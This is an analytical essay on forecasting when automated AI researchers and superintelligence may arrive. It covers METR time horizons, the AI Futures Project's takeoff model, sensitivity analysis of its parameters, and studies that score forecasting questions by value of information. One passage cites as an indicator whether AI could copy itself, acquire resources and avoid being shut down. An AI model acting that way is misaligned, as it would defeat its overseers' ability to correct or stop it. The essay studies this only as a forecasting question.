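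Multiplying by the doubling time is only an approximation, because errors about growth do not affect dates symmetrically. At the current pace, a horizon ten doublings away takes 36 months to reach. If growth is a third faster, the horizon arrives nine months sooner, at 27 months, but if growth is a third slower, it arrives eighteen months later, at 54. If growth might stop altogether, the average date is undefined, and it is better to estimate the probability that the horizon will reach the required length by the end of 2030.

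### Which horizon the milestone needs

METR's data don't show what time horizon an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher would have. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his four-month doubling time, that brings the milestone forward by about six months. The revision may have been sensible, but he based it on his judgement of the model rather than on the trend.

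Faster growth makes the choice of threshold matter less. At the old seven-month doubling time, the trend would reach a hundred-year requirement about six years after a one-month requirement. At the current rate, the gap is about three years. That is still much larger than the uncertainty about where the trend will be in two years, and testing another ten models on the same tasks would not narrow the gap.

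To reduce this uncertainty, researchers would have to measure how a model's horizon relates to how much it speeds up work inside a company. They could run trials in which engineers do randomly chosen tasks with and without AI, and repeat them with several models whose horizons METR has already measured. If the speed-up rises steadily with the horizon, they could estimate what horizon corresponds to the uplift of 20 that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder. They would still be extrapolating far beyond today's models. The Superhuman AI Researcher would be even harder to forecast because it depends on research taste, which timed coding tasks barely test.

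### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours. Ordinary jobs involve old code, earlier conversations and colleagues who change their minds. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

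OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's own researchers use coding agents in real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks therefore appears to be around three hours or a little less, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks.

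Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is wider at 80% reliability. He estimated METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times the horizon on Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, if the real-work horizon is growing equally fast. Naam thinks it is growing far more slowly, which would lengthen the delay.

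The gap seems well established, because METR's own findings support it, but its growth does not. Naam's comparison for OpenAI runs from June to October. METR's trend would predict about one doubling in that time, and ordinary shocks could hide half of it. The 80% figures are also fragile, as Naam recognises when discussing the objection that some tasks are impossible. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short even if it were excellent at the possible tasks.

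For the funder, both problems can matter more than the trend. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months, with 24 months of data and s at 0.3. Suppose also that real work always lags five doublings behind METR's tasks. The chance that the horizon will be long enough at the end of 2030, about 48 months away, depends on what the milestone needs:

| Required horizon | Chance, fixed trend | Chance, changing trend |
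|---|---|---|
| One working year, on METR's tasks | 98% | 87% |
| One working year, on real work | 77% | 65% |
| 100 working years, on METR's tasks | 61% | 56% |
| 100 working years, on real work | 14% | 28% |

The funder prefers fast grants when the chance of arrival before 2031 is above 38%. Changing the model of the trend never moves a row across that line, but the bottom row is on the other side of it from the rest. (A changing trend raises the chance in the bottom row because a distant target is easier to reach when growth might speed up.)

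A good study of the second problem would draw a random sample of the tasks a company gave its staff last month, before anyone had sorted them by how well they suit AI. AI agents would attempt the tasks, and the people who assigned them would grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the work. Running older models on the same sample would show how fast the real-work horizon has been growing, without a year's wait. The main obstacle is getting the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR this autumn.

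## Splitting a model of automated AI research: arrival dates and takeoff speed

To estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, a forecaster needs some model of what happens once AI can do all the coding. The AI Futures Project built its simulation partly to provide one. Kokotajlo wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he thought it was the best existing model of automated AI research. He did not trust it very much on arrival dates, and he trusted it less on takeoff.

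### The three stages

The first stage runs from today to the Automated Coder. The model tracks effective compute, which grows as companies buy chips and as researchers, human or AI, improve the software. The forecaster has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version derived this requirement from time horizons, so it relied on the parameter METR criticised, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

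In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the requirement. In the first, the forecaster enters today's coding uplift, its growth rate and how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the model calculates how capable an AI would have to be to do all the tasks. The second uses revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can guess the company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrives and convert it to a capability level. This is a loose guide, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips the company uses to serve customers. The forecasters run the model all three ways and take a weighted average, with the most weight on uplift.

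The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Its length depends on how good AI's research taste is when the stage begins, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. Automated coding will speed up research only a little if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

In the third stage, AI does all the research that improves AI. The fastest takeoffs in the simulation usually happen when better research taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last, with no extra chips and no better coding. This requires taste to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it doesn't, progress slows until more computing power arrives. Superintelligence comes late in this stage, and its lead over the best humans is defined as twice the gap between the best humans and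 the median professional.

### Finding the parameter that matters

Because every parameter varies from run to run, the spread of dates mixes all the forecaster's doubts together. To separate out one of them, the forecaster can fix that parameter at some value, run the model many times with everything else varying, and record the variance of the dates. Repeating this for other values in the parameter's range and averaging gives the variance that would remain, on average, for someone who knew the parameter. (With enough runs already on file, it is quicker to sort them into groups with nearly the same value of the parameter and average the variance within the groups.)

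Statisticians call the resulting fall, as a share of the original variance, the first-order sensitivity index. Modellers usually calculate it to see which inputs most affect their results. By the law of total variance, it also equals the expected proportional fall in squared error from learning the parameter exactly, so a study of the parameter cannot be expected to reduce squared error by more than that.

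The three-number version of the August model is small enough to do by hand. The number of months until the Automated Coder is

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(uplift today − 1))

Suppose each number has two equally likely values, independent of the others:

| Parameter | Low value | High value | Fall in variance from learning it | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of uplift minus one | 3 months | 7 months | 64 | 52% |
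| Coding uplift today | 1.5 | 3 | 25 | 20% |
| Uplift an Automated Coder needs | 9 | 33 | 25 | 20% |

The eight combinations give waits from 6 to 42 months, with a mean of 20 and a variance of 122. Learning the doubling time would cut the typical error from 11 months to under 8.

The three reductions in variance add up to 114, which leaves 8 unaccounted for because the parameters multiply each other. A mistake about the doubling time, for example, matters more when many doublings remain. Learning both the doubling time and today's uplift would reduce the variance by 93, slightly more than the 89 found by adding their separate reductions. In other models the difference can be large, and a parameter with an index of zero can still matter a lot in combination with another.

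All eight dates fall before 2031, and the latest is February 2030. If the funder's milestone were the Automated Coder, knowing all three numbers exactly would be worth nothing, because it would never change the choice between fast grants and building capacity. But the funder's milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the length of the second stage could still affect that choice.

### What a study could measure

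No study measures a parameter exactly, and this can change which parameter to study first. Suppose a trial that finishes by March could remove 80% of the variance in today's uplift but only 25% of the variance in its doubling time, because growth takes longer to observe. The trial would then reduce the variance of the date by 20 through today's uplift and by 16 through the doubling time, although the doubling time has a much higher index.

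Today's uplift is a good subject for a trial because people disagree about it so much. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, taking it from a METR study, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April survey. What the formula uses is uplift minus one, which is 0.04 in the first case and 3 in the second. That is a 75-fold difference, or just over six doublings, and at Kokotajlo's five-month pace it amounts to 31 months, all of it from uncertainty about the present. METR thinks its own low figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. (A forecaster who learned that today's uplift was only 1.04 would probably revise the doubling time as well, which the worked example ignores.)

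Some of the model's other parameters would be harder to study:

| Parameter | What could measure it | Useful by March 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift today | Randomised trial with a company's engineers | Yes, with access |
| Growth of uplift | The same trial, with older models included | Partly |
| AI's research taste today | Contests with human researchers on problems whose answers can be checked | Partly |
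| Dependence on chips for experiments | Randomly chosen teams working with smaller computing budgets | Only if a company agrees |
| Uplift an Automated Coder needs | Nothing direct until one exists | No |
| Growth of taste beyond the best humans | Nothing until such AI exists | No |

P-Zero Research has already done one such study on research taste. It led Lifland to raise his median for how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Halstead, who was entering his own values for the first time, drew on the same results and chose 2.69. Kokotajlo kept his estimate at 3. The remaining gap between Lifland and Kokotajlo suggests that they still disagree about how well results from contests on checkable problems apply to real research.

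Nobody can observe the uplift an Automated Coder needs, but it may matter less than the worked example's range of 9 to 33 suggests. Kokotajlo guesses 20, and the full model's median run implies 32. If uplift doubles every five months, those values are less than four months apart. When the threshold was a time horizon, guesses about the required horizon ranged from a month to a century. Switching to uplift therefore moved much of the uncertainty out of the unobservable threshold and into present-day quantities that a company could measure.

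### What the runs leave out

All of this assumes the model's equations are right. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized the equations of the project's earlier model, which was used for *AI 2027*.

One of titotal's main objections was to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months, a total that approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years from any starting point.

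If the milestone needs a horizon of ten working years, the threshold Lifland used, the curve reaches it in 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes and in 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. Starting 60 billion times lower therefore delays arrival by only eight months, whereas with a constant doubling time the delay would be more than 13 years. When a Reddit user ran the project's code with the 15-nanosecond start, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

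On this evidence, titotal was right that much of the result came from the shape of the curve. The modellers had also used the same 10% in every run. Any fixed quantity has a sensitivity index of zero, so a sensitivity check on those runs would have ranked one of the model's most influential numbers last.

Lifland read the critique before publication and agreed to remove one of the arguments for the curve. A later version also let the 10% vary, but he disagreed with titotal about method. The project's main argument for such a curve is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon will then be infinite, so at some stage it must grow faster than any exponential. That seems right, but it would also be true if the horizon grew exponentially until 2040 and only then sped up beyond that. The December 2025 model lets users who reject the argument choose an exponential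 curve or a slower one.

The forecast also depends on the model's equations. With median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. The new model gave 2032, mostly because it handled AI's contribution to research differently. The modellers said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

Running the old model more times could not have revealed this. Suppose a forecaster finds the two sets of equations equally credible, and they give mean dates of 2028 and 2032, each with a standard deviation of two years. The variance within each model is 4, and the difference between the means adds another 4. Either simulation alone would therefore capture only half the variance in the forecaster's estimate.

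Averaging over several models helps, but it can only include models that somebody has thought of. The August forecasts average over three ways of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when all three gave him similar dates. The three methods use different data but share the rest of the model, and the group acknowledged that it might have favoured its existing views when choosing the inputs. Every run of the earlier versions also left out the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from new software. The same update added this delay, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

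Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the assumption, which the model still makes, that more AI research is enough to get from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Many people who expect slow progress think this step will need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. If they are right, the model's takeoff dates could be wrong for every setting of its parameters.

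Forecasters allow for such mistakes by adjusting the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. In August, Halstead lowered the model's probability of arrival by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These adjustments are sensible, but forecasters can't use a simulation to determine how large they should be.

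They may also point the wrong way. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate. This is a reasonable way to update quickly, but it can only select from futures that the equations already allow, and the group could not determine whether the parameters or the equations were wrong.

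### How long a takeoff lasts

Much of the disagreement about takeoff amounts to disagreement about r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software quality means how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling software quality also doubles the amount of research done each month.

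Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, because the easier ideas have already been found, but it also makes the AI researchers work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^−(1−1/r) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates, but if r is below 1, they get longer.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Ten doublings if the first takes three months |
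|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 | 10 months |

An error of 0.4 in r can change the predicted length of a takeoff from six years to a year and a half. Mowshowitz similarly notes that when forecasting exponentials generally, small changes in acceleration can move dates dramatically.

Like the curve titotal criticised, the formula has the flaw of predicting infinitely many doublings in a finite time. When r is 1.2, they all fit into about nine times the length of the first doubling. In practice something would stop them, such as a limit on how good software can get, so the formula is only useful for a moderate number of doublings.

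Forecasters can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* makes this comparison, measuring effort by the number of human researchers in the field. It finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1 and implies that progress could accelerate even with fixed computing power.

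This estimate is sensitive to how researchers measure effort. Suppose software quality doubles every eight months. If total effort doubles every ten months, r is 10/8, or 1.25. If effort doubles every eight months, perhaps because each researcher has also become more productive, r is 1 and the acceleration disappears. If effort doubles every twelve months, r is 1.5.

Uncertainty about r is largely reducible in principle, because r describes how research generally responds to effort and doesn't depend on one project's luck. Someone with complete records of a company's staff, computing budgets and results could probably estimate r much better than outsiders can. The best evidence would come from timing the doublings while AI does the research on fixed hardware, but that evidence would arrive only after takeoff had begun.

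If the first doubling takes three months, the second takes 3.6 months when r is 0.8, 2.7 when r is 1.2 and 2.1 when r is 2. An observer can compare the two only after the second doubling ends. By then, 9% of the time that ten doublings take has passed when r is 0.8, 30% when r is 1.2 and 52% when r is 2. The faster the takeoff, the larger the share of it that has passed before this evidence is available, even though people most need the warning when the takeoff is fast.

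Most of the uncertainty about r will therefore remain when the funder decides on 1 March 2027. A government that could still order a pause a few months into a takeoff can decide later, so it can reduce more of that uncertainty before deciding.

### Running short of computing power

So far the calculation has assumed that doubling the quality of AI researchers doubles the research they get done. But researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

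labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power fixed, doubling the labour now multiplies the pace by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1.8. At r = 1.2, ten doublings take 28 times as long as the first instead of 6.3 times. If the first takes three months, the takeoff lasts seven years instead of 19 months. At r = 2, progress still accelerates, but ten doublings take 8.6 times as long as the first instead of 3.3 times.

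This could be too pessimistic, because better software may also let researchers run the same experiment on fewer chips. It could also be too optimistic, because in Greenblatt's formula extra labour always helps, however scarce chips are, but in reality there may be a limit to how much labour can speed up research. For example, if one-fifth of research time goes on waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, research can never go more than five times as fast, even with unlimited labour.

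We can hardly tell from today's data whether research speed has a ceiling, because formulas with and without one give similar results when AI speeds up researchers only modestly. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, research goes 3.6 times as fast under the five-fold ceiling, and 3.2 times as fast under a formula without a ceiling that gives labour and computing power equal exponents of one half. If AI makes researchers a thousand times as fast, research goes 5 times as fast with the ceiling and 32 times as fast without it.

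A company could get some of this evidence early by giving a few teams a hundredth of their usual computing budget, which would create the same imbalance between labour and chips that a takeoff would. But Davidson says much progress might come from algorithms that only work at large scale. Teams with few chips would never find those algorithms, so the experiment might not show how much progress at full scale depends on them.

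### Davidson and Cotra on the same findings

METR's study inside Anthropic gave Davidson and Ajeya Cotra new evidence about this loop. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Davidson went through the links one at a time in a note of 12 November, and revised the note six days later.

The first link is from better AI to more research labour. In the period METR studied, scores on the capabilities index rose by about two years' worth of normal progress. Davidson would have expected such a large increase in labour to require much more progress than that. A stronger first link makes an intelligence explosion more likely. He updated strongly on arrival dates for the more direct reason that AI is already speeding up research more than he had realised and is improving faster.

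The second link is from labour to total research effort. Davidson's first version said that a doubling of speed without a computing bottleneck ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen some economists endorse. The revision said only that such a doubling counted against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling doesn't test that. METR reported no signs of serious bottlenecks in the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026) regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

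The third link is from effort to better AI. Some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which suggests that effort improves AI a little more than Davidson had thought. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of this link by more, unless something else, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, grew unusually fast.

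A much stronger first link in the loop can still leave takeoff uncertain, as it does for Davidson. Let a be the number of times research labour doubles when software quality doubles, and b the number of times the pace of research doubles when labour doubles. Progress accelerates on fixed hardware if a × b × r is above 1. Suppose r is 1.2 and b is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The product is then 0.36 or 1.08 if a is 1, and 0.72 or 2.16 if a is 2. Doubling a makes the fast takeoff much faster, but the chance of acceleration is still 50%, because the product exceeds 1 only if b is 0.9.

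Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much labour the doubling required. Training compute, which contributes to overall progress, had not sped up, so software progress must have sped up more than overall progress, perhaps by a factor of two to three. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimated that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, close to the 12 times that staff reported in informal polls.

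The middle step depends heavily on the exponent for labour. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, an exponent of 0.3 implies about 21 times the labour, 0.5 implies about 6 times, and 0.7 implies about 4 times. A low exponent raises the estimate of how much labour today's AI adds, but it also makes further improvements in AI less useful for research, so a large estimate of uplift does not by itself suggest that takeoff will be fast.

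Cotra concluded that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This is compatible with Davidson's view. A simple model of his, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, also gives about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone, and his doubts are mostly about whether it can. Other forecasters disagree on the closely related question of whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%.

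Tadepalli questions the starting point that Cotra and Davidson share. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so Anthropic's computing power for experiments has probably grown faster than before. Under Greenblatt's model, doubling that growth rate would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, while METR's guess is about 80%.

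He also thinks the reported uplift is implausible. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3. That figure leaves out the benefit of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, but this benefit would have to be very large to raise the uplift to 7.

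Anthropic could settle part of this dispute by publishing how fast its computing power for experiments has grown over the past two years. If growth stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main objection would fail and Cotra's estimate would look much stronger. If the growth rate had doubled, AI's contribution would be smaller and the case for expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would be weaker. Anthropic could release this figure without describing any of its methods.

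## Asking forecasters how much they expect to learn

If Anthropic published how fast its computing power for experiments has grown, Cotra and Tadepalli would probably both revise their forecasts. To judge how informative that figure would be, a funder could ask each of them now what they would believe after seeing it. Their answers would show how much of their uncertainty the figure could remove, without requiring a model of AI research.

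The simplest version uses an indicator, an event that may or may not happen before the decision date. The forecaster gives the probability that the milestone arrives in time, the probability that the indicator happens, and the probability that the milestone arrives in time if the indicator happens. The probability of the milestone if the indicator doesn't happen can be calculated from these three, because the two possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to today's.

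With entropy (H) as the measure of uncertainty, the share that the indicator removes is

(H now − expected H afterwards) / H now

Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone 60% and the indicator 50%, and would move the milestone to 80% if the indicator happened. They must then move it to 40% if the indicator didn't happen. The entropy of the milestone forecast is 0.97 bits today. It would fall to 0.72 bits at 80% but stay at 0.97 at 40%, because 40% is as uncertain as 60%. The expected entropy afterwards is 0.85 bits, so the indicator removes about 13% of the uncertainty on average.

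An indicator that moved the forecast to 80% or 40% would still be worth nothing to the funder, because both are above 38%, the threshold at which fast grants become the better choice. One that moved it to 85% or 35% would remove 20% of the uncertainty and reduce the funder's expected loss by about 0.2 units.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this kind of calculation in *Conditional Trees* to look for good forecasting questions about AI. A conditional tree is a diagram of indicator events that lead to a final outcome, with a probability on each branch. Their final outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, not the arrival of an AI milestone, so their percentages don't measure how much of the uncertainty in AI timelines is reducible.

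The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot if they happened. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. In the end, the researchers could compare 13 questions from the interviews with 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

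Each question's score was the share of a rater's uncertainty that its answer would remove, averaged across raters. The researchers call this the percentage of maximum value of information, where the maximum is what the rater would gain from learning the outcome itself. Eleven experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six rating each one.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
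| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, housing or travel by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| No AGI with good signs of alignment exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence (popular question) | 0.28% | not asked |
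| A machine matches graduate students in a broad test before 2040 (popular question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones. This is fairly good evidence that careful interviews produce better questions, at least for these raters. But the questions from the interviews still removed only 1.2% of the uncertainty on average. The experts also ranked one of the popular questions third out of the 13 they rated, so the advantage may depend on who does the rating.

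The experts expected to learn much more from later events. For them, questions about 2030 removed 0.63% on average, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2040 to 2070. The superforecasters showed almost no difference.

The same method would work for timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, asked its expert panel in 2026 about both AGI dates and METR's time horizons. A survey could also ask panelists when they would expect AGI if the time horizon had passed a given length by a given date. Their answers would show how time-horizon results would change their AGI forecasts, which two separate forecasts don't show.

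### Events that would bring two people closer together

A companion measure, the value of discrimination, is how much an indicator is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. To measure disagreement, the institute calculates how much each person's expected log score would improve if they switched to the other's forecast and the other was right, then adds the two gains. The two people may also disagree about how likely the indicator is, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

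*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) applied it to an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, exchanged arguments about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse. They also proposed events that might change their minds by 2030. The worried group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

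The most promising indicator was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It did more than any other to reduce expected disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. For the median pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, the numbers were:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
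|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, today's forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds this | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of 22% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point smaller than today's. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

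This small narrowing depends on using the compromise probability. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15% it is 20.9. In general, if two people agree on how likely an indicator is, and neither outcome would switch the order of their forecasts, they can't expect it to reduce the gap between them, because each person's possible forecasts average to their present one. An event brings people closer on average when they disagree about whether it will happen, so the measure is useful for finding near-term disagreements that lie behind long-term ones. But either person could still learn a lot from an event with a low score.

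Some indicators were expected to increase the disagreement between the groups. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimate of the risk. The worried group gave this a 20% chance and would become more worried if it didn't happen, while the median sceptic gave it 3% and wouldn't change their estimate either way. The compromise probability therefore puts extra weight on the case in which the worried group's estimate rises, and the disagreement grows by about 10% for the median pair.

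The participants also disagreed about dates, but mostly about what follows the arrival of powerful AI. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A timeline study would need separate indicators for arrival and what comes after it.

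### Answers that don't average out

People find conditional forecasts difficult. If someone gives an indicator a 50% chance, and a milestone a 60% chance if the indicator happens, those numbers imply at least a 30% chance of the milestone. Giving the milestone 20% overall would then be a contradiction. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of answers for this mistake and asked people to correct any they found. They discarded six sets that were still contradictory and seven that implied a catastrophe was certain or impossible if the indicator didn't happen.

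A 2% failure rate is reassuring, but the check catches only impossible answers. People may also change their minds while answering. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who starts at 10%, thinks about a related event, and then gives conditional forecasts that average 13%. The post treats this inconsistency as a sign that the event is informative. That seems wrong for dividing uncertainty, because the expert learned something by thinking about the event and might learn nothing more from finding out whether it happened.

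Suppose the event has a 50% chance of happening and is irrelevant, so the expert, who originally said 10%, now says 13% whether or not it happens. Comparing both answers with the original 10% would make the event appear to remove 1.4% of the uncertainty. If the researchers ask only what the expert would believe if the event happened, they would calculate 7% for the other case by subtraction, and the apparent reduction would rise to 1.6%. Either way, an irrelevant question would score higher than the 1.2% average of the interview questions about 2030.

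Researchers can avoid most of this problem by asking for all four probabilities, showing forecasters what their answers imply, and letting them revise the starting forecast before calculating anything. One sceptic in the collaboration revised their forecast unprompted. They had guessed that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing it, almost certainly upwards. They then realised this meant their present forecast was too low, and raised it tenfold.

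### Dramatic events, tiny probabilities and overlaps

Forecasters may expect to learn little from a question about an alarming event if the event is unlikely. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. But they thought this had only about a one in 400 chance of happening, and the question was expected to remove about 0.01% of the median sceptic's uncertainty. Such events are worth watching for because they would call for a quick response, but a funder is unlikely to learn much by waiting for them.

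But a rare event can score highly when the outcome being forecast is also very unlikely. In the conditional trees study, one superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance and gave a 0.5% chance to AI shutting many people out of money, voting or travel. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of extinction to 10%. By these answers, the question removes 25% of their uncertainty, while the other seven raters averaged about 0.5%. If they had said 2% instead of 10%, the score would have been under 3%. With squared error instead of entropy, the original answers give about 5%. One person's guess about a very unlikely situation therefore accounts for most of the question's 3.55% average, the second highest in the study.

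Timeline forecasts should suffer less from this, because a forecaster who gives a milestone a 30% or 60% chance of arriving before 2031 doesn't have to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

Shares from different indicators can't simply be added. Suppose two reports would each remove 13% of the uncertainty in the earlier example. Reading both would remove only 13% if they always agree, but about 24% if their errors are independent. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that it hadn't asked participants in the collaboration how the indicators were related, so nobody can work out how much uncertainty all of them together would have removed.

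In a follow-up survey by McCaslin and colleagues, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. If all four bad events happened, their average estimate of the probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, 0.3 times as high. This is the right way to handle overlap, but the number of combinations doubles with every added question, so ten questions would need 1,024.

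### How stable the answers are

The rankings in both studies depend on very few people. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between the average scores of any two questions. The superforecasters' ratings of the 2030 questions after a minute's thought barely correlated (0.03) with their ratings two months later, when they took about 20 minutes. For questions about later dates the correlation was 0.99, but the top question scored high because of one person both times, and for most of the others the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4.

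Even the direction of an update can be unstable. In the collaboration, the worried group estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI caused escalating disasters. Their median was 37% on a quick version of the question and 17% on a more carefully worded version that people spent about an hour on. A disaster might show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute offered the second explanation when a reader asked why experts in the trees study would become more worried after a different kind of warning.

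A timeline survey would face the same ambiguity. If a government restricted the training of large models, one forecaster might move their dates later because the restriction would slow progress, while another might move them earlier because they see the restriction as evidence of rapid progress. Researchers should ask forecasters for their reasons as well as their numbers.

### Poor questions or irreducible uncertainty

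Low scores don't prove that the uncertainty is irreducible, because somebody might think of a better question. Questions that came from interviews scored nine times as high as the popular ones, so the popular questions scored low partly because they were poorly chosen. In the collaboration, each person's most informative question removed a median of 5.3% of the uncertainty in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Those figures are probably too high, because choosing the highest of more than 30 scores for each person favours scores that are inflated by error.

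The long wait between 2030 and 2100 probably explains more of the low scores. This fits the experts' ratings, as they expected to learn about nine times as much from events from 2040 onwards. An indicator next spring could be much closer in time to a milestone that may arrive within a few years, so low scores for extinction in 2100 are weak evidence that little can be learned about timelines.

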